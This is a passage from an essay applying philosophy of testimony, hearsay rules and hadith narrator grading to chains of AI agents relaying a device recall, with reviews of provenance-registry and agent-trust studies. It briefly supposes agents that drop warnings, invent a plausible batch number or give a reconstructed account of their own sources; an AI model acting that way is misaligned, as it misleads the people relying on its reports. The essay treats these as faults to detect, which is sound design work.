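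Jennifer Lackey devised the best-known counterexamples to transmission. In one, a devout creationist named Stella teaches biology to nine-year-olds. She thinks her job is to present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her.

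Something similar can happen in the recall chain. Suppose the developer trained the summarizing agent's model before the recall, so it answers that batch 417 is fine when asked without being shown the report. When told to condense the search agent's report, it writes "Batch 417 is under recall", as a relay should. Lackey explains such cases by the reliability of the speaker's statements, whatever the speaker believes, so on her account the mismatch between the model's own answer and its summary does no harm.

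Paul Faulkner replies that the case only shows that speakers can pass on what other people know. The biologists behind Stella's books knew that humans evolved, and their knowledge reached her pupils even though she didn't have it herself. Carter and Nickel point out in *On Testimony and Transmission* that this doesn't settle the underlying disagreement. Faulkner thinks the pupils know because someone earlier in the chain knew, while Lackey thinks they know because Stella's words are reliable, and the biologists matter only because they help explain that reliability.

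Carter and Nickel also describe an eight-year-old boy who phones an internet provider for his father, who has laryngitis. The boy repeats the provider's instructions without understanding them, and his father follows them to repair the router. A defender of transmission can class this as hearsay, in which the boy passes words along without judging their reliability, as an answering machine would. A summarizing agent is somewhere between the boy and Stella. It has to get the meaning right because it chooses new words, but it usually has no more basis than the boy for vouching for the content.

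Robert Audi raises a different problem, which applies well to AI relays. Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, so her pupils may be lucky that the school required something true. If they have reason to think the school requires only truths, their belief no longer rests on her word alone. Carter and Nickel object that by this standard hardly anything learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge. That seems a fair objection to Audi's use of the word "testimonial", but the problem still matters in practice. An agent that faithfully condenses whatever it receives will do the same with a false report, so the purchasing agent needs evidence about what went into the relay as well as about the relay itself.

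### A doubt that drops out on the way

In Lackey's second case, a neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that implants are disturbing her vision, and she has good reason to believe it. She still trusts her eyes, sees a badger in a field, and mentions it to her friend Bradley, who knows nothing about the surgeon. Millicent's reason for doubt defeats her justification, so she doesn't know there was a badger. But Bradley seems to know there was one, because he has good grounds for trusting her and no reason for doubt.

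Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, considers this the strongest counterexample, since Millicent is sincere and there are no experts behind her to supply the missing knowledge. The case is also a problem for the inheritance view. Bradley could hardly have inherited his justification from Millicent, because her total evidence doesn't justify her belief.

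Suppose the search agent's document reader returns "417" with a warning that it may be misreading digits. The warning is a false alarm. The search agent reports the number without the warning, so no later agent sees it. If Lackey is right about Bradley, the purchasing agent can know that batch 417 is under recall even though the search agent, which had the warning, was not entitled to believe it. The purchasing agent is in a better position than the search agent because the warning was left out.

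This is a poor reason to let agents drop warnings. The case supports dropping them only because the surgeon was wrong, and most warnings about misread digits deserve attention. The purchasing agent also can't distinguish a chain that dropped a false alarm from one that dropped a valid warning.

It is also unclear whether a recipient that hasn't seen the warning is still justified in believing the report. The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer actually has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts the hearer ought to have. If the purchasing agent was instructed to read the log containing the warning, it arguably has a normative defeater even if it never opened the log. If the operator deletes logs after an hour, the agent may have no defeater. Its justification would then depend partly on the operator's record-keeping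 rules, which is odd but perhaps right.

### An agent that accepts whatever it receives

The third case targets the first half of the transmission view. Bill can't help believing anything Sue says. Sue sees an orca and tells him so. Bill has no evidence against her, but he would have believed her even with overwhelming evidence that she was lying. Lackey concludes that Sue knows and Bill doesn't. Graham and Bachman think defenders of transmission can accept this, because they have generally held that irrational acceptance blocks the transfer of knowledge.

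A coordinating agent that forwards every summary is like Bill. Its acceptance of a report adds no support, because it would have accepted the opposite report too. The purchasing agent would therefore be wrong to treat the forwarding as a second opinion.

How much a hearer needs to scrutinize reports depends on the false ones it might easily encounter. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, works out what follows if knowledge requires reliable belief, a premise she goes on to revise. On that premise, the hearer needs a filter that would catch every false report it might easily encounter, and needs no filter if it wouldn't easily encounter any. A credulous coordinating agent could meet this condition while all its subagents copy notices correctly, but it would stop meeting it once an operator added a careless one, even if the next report came from a good subagent. Lackey gives a human example,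 in which a visitor to Chicago happens to ask directions from the only reliable person in a neighbourhood full of liars and incompetents. The speaker knows the directions are right, but the visitor was just lucky to ask that person.

A speaker can also know something and still fail to pass that knowledge on. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined George, who always recognizes a Médoc as a Bordeaux but wrongly thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking a Médoc, George knows that he had a Bordeaux. Dretske thinks George's friend can't learn this from him, because George would have said the same after a Chianti. A search agent that recognizes recalls but also labels milder safety advisories as recalls has the same defect. It may be right about batch 417, but the recipient can't tell from its message whether the notice was a recall or an advisory.

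### Whether someone has to know at first hand

Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist who asks for evidence of a speaker's competence, also defends a strong version of the view that testimony depends on its source. In a passage that Yu quotes, she holds that knowledge gained by trusting testimony is "always and necessarily knowledge at second-hand", which means somebody must have it at first hand. According to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a chain of testimony must likewise lead back to a speaker who knows directly, for example by perception.

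Beyond the analogy with memory, Fricker and Faulkner argue that relying on a speaker involves believing that the speaker knows. If the speaker doesn't know, the hearer's belief rests on a falsehood, so in their view it can't be knowledge. Graham and Bachman reply that people sometimes gain knowledge by way of a false belief. For example, a buyer who thinks a batch contains 1,010 devices when it contains 1,000 can still work out, and know, that it contains more than 500.

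Carter and Nickel try to construct a chain in which no speaker knows what they report. Three devout physicists each expect to show that a certain particle can't be observed, but one of them observes it. The other two, refereeing for a journal, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes it, because it conflicts with their faith, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her physics class. If her pupils come to know that the particle exists, then even the version of transmission that requires only the first speaker to know is false.

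Tyler Burge answers cases of this sort by saying that the knowledge belongs to the chain as a whole, as it can with a long proof that no single mathematician fully grasps. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. A scientific instrument that displays its readings in words can give its user knowledge, and nobody insists that the instrument knows anything. The comparison applies even more strongly to AI. If a sensor on the production line detects a fault, a program publishes the recall automatically, and four agents relay it to a hospital manager, it would be strange to deny that the manager can learn of the recall this way merely because nobody earlier in the chain believed there was one.

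Fricker's demand that the chain start from an observation seems worth keeping. The sensor satisfies it, and so does a search agent that reads a notice. A summarizing agent that fills in a likely batch number doesn't satisfy it, no matter how many agents repeat the number afterwards.

Defenders of transmission also reply that the pupils in these cases treat the speaker's words as a reliable sign, as a farmer might treat the behaviour of cattle before rain, so they have knowledge but not *testimonial* knowledge. In response, Graham and Bachman imagine a pupil who simply believes a teacher who knows, and then a duplicate of that pupil who has Stella as the teacher. The two pupils' minds are the same, so if the first relied on the teacher's word, the second did too. It is hard to say whether a purchasing agent relies on words as testimony or as a reliable sign, but its chance of being wrong is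 the same either way.

Stephen Wright proposes a more promising reply, which weakens the principle so that the speaker needs only good grounds for the claim, whether or not she believes it. That covers Stella, who has read the books. It handles Lackey's Bertha less well. Bertha's brain lesions make her mistake deer for horses and then lie about what she saw, so she says "deer" when she sees a deer. Similarly, one software agent might reverse a yes/no field and the next might reverse it back. Every report that leaves the pair is correct, though the value passed between them is always wrong. Someone who judged the chain by its output would rate it highly, but if a developer fixed only one of the two bugs, the reports would come out wrong.

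### Passing a challenge back

On the assurance view, the hearer's justification comes from the relationship between speaker and hearer. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Moran's later book illustrates the difference. If you see a friend walk to the fridge, evidently wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend tells you there is, the friend has also freely taken responsibility for the truth of what you now believe.

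In Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), a speaker who tells someone something takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. Telling, as Hinchman defines it, requires the hearer to recognize that the speaker, in asserting something, intends three things: that the hearer gain a reason to believe it, that the hearer recognize this intention, and that the reason come directly from that recognition. Critics object that small children can't recognize such complex intentions, even though they learn from what people tell them. It is at least as doubtful that AI agents recognize them.

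Lackey objects that the assurance doesn't seem to make the listener's belief any better justified. If Evelyn overhears your friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open, and she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems as well justified as yours, though nobody assured her of anything. Agents that share a log are constantly in Evelyn's position. The purchasing agent may read a message that the summarizing agent addressed to the coordinating agent, and not being the addressee doesn't weaken its grounds for believing the message.

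Conversely, it seems possible to have excellent grounds for believing a speaker who is only speculating and so guarantees nothing. *Assertion, Testimony, And The Epistemic Significance of Speech* describes a speaker with such high standards that even her speculations are highly reliable, and a hearer who knows this from her track record.

Moran and Hinchman can add that an assurance justifies belief only if the speaker is reliable. Lackey responds that reliability then appears to provide all the justification. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, finds a role for assurance in Hinchman's idea that a good teller adjusts to the hearer's needs. Someone who has just had food poisoning needs a stricter answer about whether leftovers are safe than a friend would need for herself. Similarly, a hospital may need a stricter answer about a recall than a search agent would normally give, and each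 relay between them makes it less likely that the search agent had this information.

Assurance also explains why people who are challenged on a secondhand claim often refer the challenger to whoever told them, a practice philosophers call epistemic buck-passing. In Nickel's example, Frost says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and the hearer repeats this to Macy, who asks for proof. The hearer can reply that Frost said so, and it is then up to Frost to give reasons. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, say that Sanford Goldberg uses buck-passing to argue that even a reductionist can accept testimonial knowledge as a distinctive kind. Baker and Clark think that a stronger form of buck-passing supports the anti-reductionists instead.

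If Frost got the information from somebody else, we have to ask that person for the reasons. Suppose the hospital manager asks the purchasing agent why it cancelled the order. The purchasing agent refers the manager to the coordinating agent, which refers the manager to the summarizing agent, which refers the manager to the search agent. But the search agent was a subagent that returned its result without its reasoning, and its session has ended.

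An operator could start the same model again and show it the same notice. The new session may give excellent reasons for thinking that batch 417 is under recall, but those reasons don't explain why the earlier session wrote what it did. A log can show which notice the search agent opened, but it doesn't provide a justification for choosing that notice over another. That leaves a person, normally the operator, to answer for the report, and Sparrow and Flenady would have held that person responsible from the start.

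People can learn from the letters of the dead, so a speaker's disappearance doesn't by itself destroy knowledge. But the hearer does lose a reason for confidence that Nickel derives from buck-passing. Speakers who expect to answer for their claims take more care over them, and hearers who realize this have an extra reason to believe those claims. A subagent that ends with its reply will never have to answer for it, so any extra care has to come from its training or from an operator who checks its work.

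The coordinating agent is still running, so it could take over the responsibility. If it writes "The summarizing agent reports that batch 417 is under recall", a challenge to the claim passes through it to the summarizing agent. If it states without attribution that the batch is under recall, it presents the claim as its own, and on the assurance view others should then be able to get the grounds from it. Designers could sensibly allow an agent to drop the attribution only if it keeps a copy of the source.

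The buck can also mean responsibility for making a decision. Nickel notes that President Truman meant this by the sign on his desk that read "The buck stops here." The purchasing agent can pass back a demand for reasons, but it still has to decide about the order.

### Whether support arrives whole or by degrees

On the transmission and inheritance views, the last agent in a working chain has the same knowledge or evidence as the first, however many relays there are. If the chain breaks, the last agent gets nothing from the source. Length matters only because a longer chain has more places to break. Assurance also ends all at once, at the point where nobody can answer for the claim any more.

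A recipient that infers from reliability, by contrast, has only the message and what it knows about the chain. Every relay that sometimes makes mistakes weakens the inference, even if it made none this time. With the 10% prior and 5% chance of reversal assumed for the recall example, the purchasing agent should be about 68% confident in the report if it comes directly from the search agent, and about 41% confident if it comes through all three relays.

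The two approaches therefore give different verdicts on the same message, "Batch 417 is under recall":

| What happened in the chain | If knowledge is transmitted | If the recipient infers from reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents passed on the notice's answer correctly | The purchasing agent can know | About 41% |
| The summarizing agent lost the report, filled in a likely answer and happened to be right | It doesn't know | About 41% |
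| The notice didn't list batch 417, and one agent reversed the answer | It doesn't know, and the message is false | About 41% |

The last column is the same in every row because the purchasing agent has the same evidence in each. The agent can't tell which row it is in, so it has to act on that column. An engineer who later examines the chain can use the middle column, since the second row describes a fault that needs fixing even though the message was true.

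Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, argue that the two verdicts can't in general both be right, even if one describes the knowledge and the other the confidence. They assume that knowing something requires a degree of belief above some threshold. A speaker can be above that threshold while a hearer who started out doubtful stays below it, even after correctly revising that doubt in light of the report. This can happen even in a short chain. The search agent has read the notice and may be entirely sure of it, but the purchasing agent, reasoning properly from its own starting point, still sees almost a one-in-three chance that there is no recall. The first half of the transmission view then fails.

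If the purchasing agent's low prior is itself a defeater, as a defender of transmission might say, then almost every surprising report has a defeater, and surprising reports are often the ones most worth sending. The defender might instead say that hearers should believe what they are told without calculating how likely it is to be true. That works only until the hearer learns the error rate, which is surely a reason for doubt. An agent whose operator had never measured the relays would then count as knowing more than one whose operator had.

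Jäger and Shackel argue against the second half as well, because a hearer who already leaned towards a claim can cross the threshold on the word of a speaker who falls short of it. Peter Graham gives a case in which the hearer's own knowledge makes up for what the speaker lacks. Judy and Trudy are twins who work in a library. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue and tells Bill on the phone, but she has never heard of Trudy and would have taken her for Judy. Bill was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, so he can know from Susan's report that it was Judy, although Susan doesn't know it herself.

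The purchasing agent could be in Bill's position. If the notice is a poor scan, the search agent may be unable to rule out that the number is 477. If the purchasing agent has the manufacturer's full list of batches and 477 isn't on it, the purchasing agent can rule that number out and should then be more confident than the agent that read the notice.

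## Tracing the chain and grading each agent in it

The purchasing agent could rule out batch 477 only because it knew that the search agent had worked from a poor scan. A one-line summary would rarely mention the scan, and it wouldn't show whether the summarizing agent copied the batch number or filled in a likely one. To tell such cases apart, the purchasing agent needs what computer scientists call provenance, a record of what happened at each relay.

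### What to record at each relay

Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, proposes attaching to every claim an ordered list of everything that handled it, with the time, the version and a pointer to the log of each step. For the recall report, the summarizing agent's entry might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What the purchasing agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Summarizing agent, version 3.2 | Look up how accurate that version has been |
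| Input | The search agent's report, with a link to the stored text | Compare the summary with the text it condenses |
| Operation | Summarized | Work out which mistakes are likely |
| Time | 9:14 on 3 June | Check whether a newer notice has appeared since |
| Previous entry | The search agent's, at 9:12 | Notice if a link is missing |

Existing formats cover much of this. W3C PROV is a general standard for recording where data came from, and PROV-AGENT extends it to AI agents. Raja points out that such formats record what each agent did without grading how well that agent usually performs.

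The operation an agent performs matters because copying and inferring cause different errors. Raja calls a step destructive if it can only lose or corrupt information, as when a program extracts text from a PDF. A generative step, such as writing an answer from several documents, can also repair an earlier mistake or introduce a new claim. Raja counts summaries that lose detail as destructive, but that seems wrong for a language model's summary, because a model that has lost the batch number can still make up a plausible one.

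### Hearsay within hearsay

US courts have long had to deal with statements that reach them through several people. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless it fits an exception. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 805, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, they also exclude a hearsay statement that contains another unless each part fits an exception.

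The official comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* gives the example of a hospital record in which a nurse noted what a patient said. The nurse's note and the patient's statement must each fit a hearsay exception. A trustworthy nurse can't make up for a patient whose statement fits no exception, or vice versa. The exceptions can differ. In the example from North Dakota Courts' *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, a dying person repeats a description that someone else gave of an event while watching it, and each statement is admitted under its own exception.

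Each layer needs examining because every speaker can introduce new errors. The drafters' note in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists three things to consider in evaluating a witness: perception, memory and narration. Even if the patient is accurate, the nurse could mishear the answer, forget part of it or write it down badly. In roughly the same way, the summarizing agent could misread its input, lose part of it in a long context window or word the result badly.

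Rule 805 doesn't itself govern the recall chain, because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reported that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee thinks AI output raises the same concerns as expert evidence, so its redrafted Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof. The committee did not recommend adopting the rule yet and plans to study it further. The draft doesn't require separate proof for each system in a chain, so an expert could vouch for the coordinating agent even if the weakness was in the search agent.

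Rule 805 has the right structure for a model of AI chains, but it gives too little information because each layer only passes or fails. A statement that has gone through five people, each covered by an exception, is as admissible as one that has gone through two, and the jury has to decide how much weight to give it. The exceptions also mostly concern the circumstances in which someone spoke, while the purchasing agent needs to know the speaker's track record.

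### Chains of narrators in hadith scholarship

Between roughly the eighth and thirteenth centuries, Islamic scholars developed a method, which Raja summarizes, that does grade the speakers. They used it to judge hadith, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. After he died in 632, these reports passed through ever longer chains of people, some of whom misremembered or invented them.

Every report carries an *isnad*, the full list of people who passed it on. Scholars compiled biographical works on these narrators and graded each one for integrity and for precision. They needed both grades because honesty and a good memory don't always go together. Scholars could lower a narrator's grades when they found errors and raise them when other reports confirmed the narrator's accuracy. Grades could also vary with the material, so scholars might trust a narrator's reports from one teacher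 but doubt those from another.

A chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator, and a missing narrator automatically lowers the grade. Independent chains that carry the same report can raise it. Hadith scholars then examine the content, or *matn*, separately, because a chain of good narrators can still pass on a defective text. The final grade is sound, good, weak or fabricated.

Modern historians have questioned how well this worked. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later jurists had extended many chains backwards to attach their doctrines to earlier and more authoritative speakers. On that view, an impressive chain might even be a sign that someone had improved it. G. H. A. Juynboll raised further doubts in 1983 after closely analysing the chains and texts. Harald Motzki has been more willing to use the chains as evidence, but only after comparing them with the wording of the reports.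 If versions of a report differ in ways that match the branches of its chains, the chains probably reflect how the report really spread.

Schacht's objection applies to AI agents too, because a list of narrators is itself a report and can be wrong. If the purchasing agent asks the coordinating agent where the recall report came from, the reply may be a plausible reconstruction. The software that runs the agents should therefore record each step as the relay happens, without relying on any agent's account of itself. Raja adds that recording a step at the time takes almost no work, while recovering it later means reconstructing information that nobody saved. An operator who keeps the messages can also use Motzki's method and check whether the summary shares details with the report it supposedly condenses.

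### A registry of agents and a decision table

Raja borrows the structure of hadith criticism for AI systems that build up a store of knowledge, and takes no position on whether any hadith is authentic. The design uses two database tables. The first has a row for each claim, which records its chain, the period for which it holds and any later claim that replaced it. The second is a registry with a row for each agent in each subject, which records the agent's model version and grade (reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected). The registry includes an error rate only if somebody has measured it, because Raja worries that a decimal looks more precise than the evidence behind it.

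Tests, audits, contradictions and human reviews raise or lower an agent's grade. Raja leaves the thresholds for these changes to whoever runs the system. When a developer releases a new version of an agent's model, the agent becomes ungraded until someone evaluates it again.

When a claim arrives, the system first checks that the chain has no gap. It then looks up every agent's grade in the relevant subject and gives the chain the lowest of them. (That rule takes no account of how long the chain is, which matters for calculating a probability.) A separate program compares the claim with what the system already holds, and may find that it agrees, that it contradicts something or that there is no way to tell. The two results together determine what happens:

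| Chain | Content agrees | Content contradicts something | No way to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, every agent reliable | Use it | Send to a human reviewer | Use it with a caveat |
| Complete, but an agent is ungraded or only acceptable | Use it with a caveat and look for corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| A weak agent or a missing link | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
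| A rejected agent | Reject the claim and quarantine the agent | Reject the claim and quarantine the agent | Reject the claim and quarantine the agent |

Suppose the search and coordinating agents are reliable on recall notices, but the developer updated the summarizing agent yesterday, so it is ungraded. If the system has no other evidence about batch 417, the report has to wait until a person checks it. Somebody also has to stop the order in the meantime, because holding the report may not prevent the purchase of a faulty device.

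Raja considers a contradiction from a fully reliable chain the most informative case, because either the world has changed or the system already held false information. This case would be routine for recalls. A stock list will usually show a batch as fit for sale until the day it is recalled, so every true recall could end up with the reviewer.

In an earlier trial of the content check, a prototype read undergraduate physics textbooks and found 19 contradictions, all of which Raja confirmed by hand. For example, one passage gave momentum as mass times velocity, and another gave a photon's momentum as Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. Both are correct for different kinds of object. All 19 contradictions were like this, so the trial showed that the prototype could notice real conflicts but not that it could catch a false claim.

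### The test on 20,000 textbook claims

For the main test, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, half from the OpenStax *University Physics* volumes and half from Crowell's *Light and Matter* series. Each claim passed through one of two simulated scrapers, which extract text, and one of two simulated ingestion models, which turn the text into an entry. Raja set how often each agent corrupted a claim by swapping digits, flipping signs, dropping a "not" and so on. Audits of 30% of the claims supplied the agents' grades, which the system then applied to the other 14,001. In this test, an error means that a simulated agent altered the text, whether or not the claim was correct physics.

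| Simulated agent | Share of claims it corrupted, by design | Grade it earned, over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 |
| Better ingestion model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Worse ingestion model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in one |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

Detecting the worse ingestion model is the clearest success, because Raja deliberately gave it no starting grade and the audits still exposed it. The system then quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected agent, and its log showed which grade was responsible for each. This shows that the software applied its rule correctly, but not that the rule is good. An agent that corrupts 15% of its claims leaves most of them intact, so the quarantine probably held far more true claims than false ones.

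The older scraper was the worst agent in the experiment, and the registry never graded it. Raja attributes this to the scraper handling too few of the audited claims in any one subject. That is a real risk for any registry that grades agents by subject, but the explanation doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper. Raja reports assigning the two scrapers to claims uniformly at random, so each should have handled around 3,000 of the roughly 6,000 claims set aside for audit. The quarantine doesn't fit an even split either, since the worse ingestion model should then have been in about half the chains, not 29%. Whatever the cause, leaving the scraper ungraded was dangerous, because the decision table treats an ungraded agent the same as an acceptable one.

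Two comparisons were inconclusive. In one, Raja tested whether the system let through fewer errors than a simpler method that served the same share of claims. The system never served more than 4.8% of claims in that test, however much human review the experiment allowed. None of those claims was corrupted, while the simpler method had error rates of 15% to 16% when it served between 20% and 90% of claims. But a system that serves so few claims ought to make fewer mistakes, and a simulated reviewer who was never wrong settled the cases sent for review.

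The simpler method was supposed to use a model's own confidence in each claim. Raja instead based the confidence scores on surface features of the text, such as whether it contained a formula, and fixed the scores before corrupting any claims. They averaged 0.853 for corrupted claims and 0.848 for clean ones. The test therefore can't show whether a model's real confidence would help, even for agents that don't inflate their own ratings.

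Other settings raised the share of claims served to 10.0%, but as Raja made the registry slower to downgrade agents, it went from recovering two of the four designed grades to recovering none. Larger audits cut the share served from 10.0% to 5.9% because the default policy penalized reliable agents for occasional errors. Raja blames the low ceiling mainly on the content check, which compared words and couldn't judge most ordinary prose, so the decision table held those claims for review.

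A modern language model could probably judge far more of the prose, though nobody has yet run the test that way. The content check could be much simpler for a recall, because it only has to compare a short claim with one notice.

### Whether language models learn whom to trust

Somebody has to carry out the audits for Raja's registry. It would take less effort if the purchasing agent could work out for itself which informants are reliable, as people do with colleagues.

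Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested this by showing a model five earlier questions with other agents' answers, then a new question with the same agents' new answers. A preliminary experiment used two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. After training, a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, solved 83.8% of coding problems when it could also see the agents' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the two agents' roles on the final question only, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but Llama scored 85.1%. It had been judging the new answers and ignoring the history. When both agents were wrong, its score fell to 20.3%.

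To address this, the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. They tested this with four agents, one that was always right and three that argued fluently for wrong answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the history and 96.7% with the profiles. Qwen 3-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, went from 70.0% to 85.6%. The gains were less consistent on a harder set of science questions, but that set had only 40 questions, so a single answer changed the score by 2.5 points.

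The models correctly named the most reliable agent 82% to 100% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. On the science questions, the larger models were right at least 85% of the time, but the two small ones were right only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The small models probably did worse because the history didn't mark which of the agents' answers were correct, so a model that couldn't answer the old questions itself had little basis for grading the agents. The purchasing agent would have the same difficulty with a history of recall reports unless it also had the notices.

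The agents also differed far more in reliability than agents in most real systems do. An agent that gets 5% of its reports wrong has about a 77% chance of getting five in a row right, so a history of five reports would usually look the same as a perfect agent's.

A model that learns to rely on an agent's record can be misled when that agent is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues again made the reliable agent wrong on the final question, Gemini 3 Flash's score on the general-knowledge set fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it checked more for itself. When all four agents were wrong on the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 35.0% with a version of the method that named the most reliable agent, compared with 72.5% with no history. Having the model work out its own answer separately before weighing the others raised the 35.0% to 55.0%. A purchasing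 agent with any relevant knowledge should therefore form a view about batch 417 before it reads who said what.

Trust also changes over time. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this by how much models would spend to check a teammate. In the game, four agents each know one part of a password, and the team escapes when one of them submits the full password. Checking a teammate's part costs one of an agent's four coins. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. Chen compared how much each model checked when it remembered earlier games with how much it checked when it didn't.

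When a teammate was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less. GPT-5.1 went from 2.80 checks per game to 0.42, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.16 to 5.69. Under the schedules that included failures, Gemini's agents survived 44% of the time, against 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths came from games in which nobody submitted a password. Chen's agents checked one another far more readily than those that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed, perhaps because the game listed checking as a move and set what an agent had to give up to do it.

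The models differed in whom they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at the scripted teammate when it had no history, and 48% after that teammate made one early mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not single out the teammate and checked everyone more than they would have with a reliable teammate. If the purchasing agent behaved like the Claude models, one bad summary could lead it to check a search agent more, even though that agent had done nothing wrong. A chain record would help because it shows which relay introduced the mistake.

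The timing of mistakes mattered more than it should have. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed. After two failures several games apart, it aimed only 24% there, even though one of those failures was more recent. A recipient that counted errors would treat the two records alike. The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failure and five for the perfect teammate, and the puzzles were easy arithmetic. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's impressions to track each agent's errors.

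*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether newer models make the right decisions based on what they learn about a partner. It used 324 scenarios of three decisions each, with rules exact enough to calculate the best choice at every point. Average accuracy ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made all three decisions correctly in 314 of the scenarios.

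The weaker models often noticed the evidence but overreacted to it. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract if a partner succeeded and switch to a more expensive performance contract if the partner failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure. Models also paid for checks that could not affect what they did next. Of 108 unnecessary checks in one group of scenarios, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free.

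Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities that each partner was in good or bad condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five wrong that it had previously gotten right. A purchasing agent might likewise have accurate grades for every agent in the chain and still misuse them. It is safer to have ordinary software look up the grades and apply a fixed rule, and leave the model to read the messages.

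### When a grade is missing, old or from another subject

Often neither a registry nor a model's own memory has anything directly relevant about an agent. Every new agent starts without a grade. Raja suggests giving it a provisional one from published benchmark scores or from tests of the software. That is a reasonable start, but the registry should mark the grade as provisional and show how many comparisons support it. If neither is available, the purchasing agent can use the average grade for similar agents doing similar work, and an operator should compare some of the new agent's reports with their sources before much depends on them. Raja also recommends watching for agents that stay ungraded. After the experience with the older scraper, an operator should treat a grade that stays missing as a fault in the registry.

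A missing link is worse than a missing grade because the purchasing agent can't look up an average for it. The gap could be a simple copying step or three further agents. Raja's rule of treating the whole chain as weak is a sensible default, but an operator can sometimes do better if the messages on either side of the gap survive. If the search agent's stored report and the coordinating agent's message both list batch 417 as under recall, whatever happened in between did not change the answer. If they differ, the chain effectively starts after the gap, from an unknown source.

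One of Chu and Huang's scenarios shows how much a grade based on an old record is worth. A partner has a 70% chance of being good at a job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner, which then has an even chance of being good or bad. Chu and Huang calculate its chance of success on the next job of the same kind as 73.5% if the first job went well and 51% if it went badly. The other figures below follow from the same assumptions.

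| Result of the first job | Chance of success with no update | Chance of success after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| Not observed | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Failure | 45.0% | 51.0% |

A good record and a bad one lead to forecasts 37.5 points apart without the update and 22.5 points apart with it. The second gap is 60% as large as the first because there is a 60% chance that the update changed nothing. An old grade should therefore count for less after an update, in proportion to how likely the update was to change the agent's performance on that task. An operator can estimate that likelihood by running the new version on notices the old version has already handled.

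After an update, an agent should lose a good grade but keep a bad one until new tests clear it. Raja's simpler rule wipes the grade after every update, which is prudent for an agent with a good record but a mistake for one with a bad record. A rejected agent would become ungraded, and readers using the decision table would then treat it like an acceptable one merely because its developer had released a new version. In Chu and Huang's scenario, forgetting the failure would raise the forecast from 51% to 67.2%.

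Some updates are also unannounced. Raja warns that a company hosting a model can change it without changing the version name, which would leave an outdated grade in the registry. Operators who rent a hosted model need to repeat their tests on a schedule, even if the version name hasn't changed.

An agent's record on one subject may be no guide to its reliability on another. Chu and Huang's scenario also includes a second kind of job, and the rules make success at it independent of success at the first. In five pairs of histories, the difference in evidence did not change the best choice, and every model got at least four of the pairs right.

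Subjects are seldom fully independent, and how much an agent's record in one tells us about another depends on what the agent has to do in each. Suppose the coordinating agent has an excellent record of forwarding delivery schedules. Copying dates and order numbers is much like copying a batch number, so the record is decent evidence that "417" will arrive as "417". It is hardly any evidence that the agent can tell a recall from a safety advisory, because forwarding a schedule never required that judgement. The operation recorded for each relay shows whether the agent was copying or classifying, and so which part of its record applies.

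## Measuring what is lost and altered at each relay

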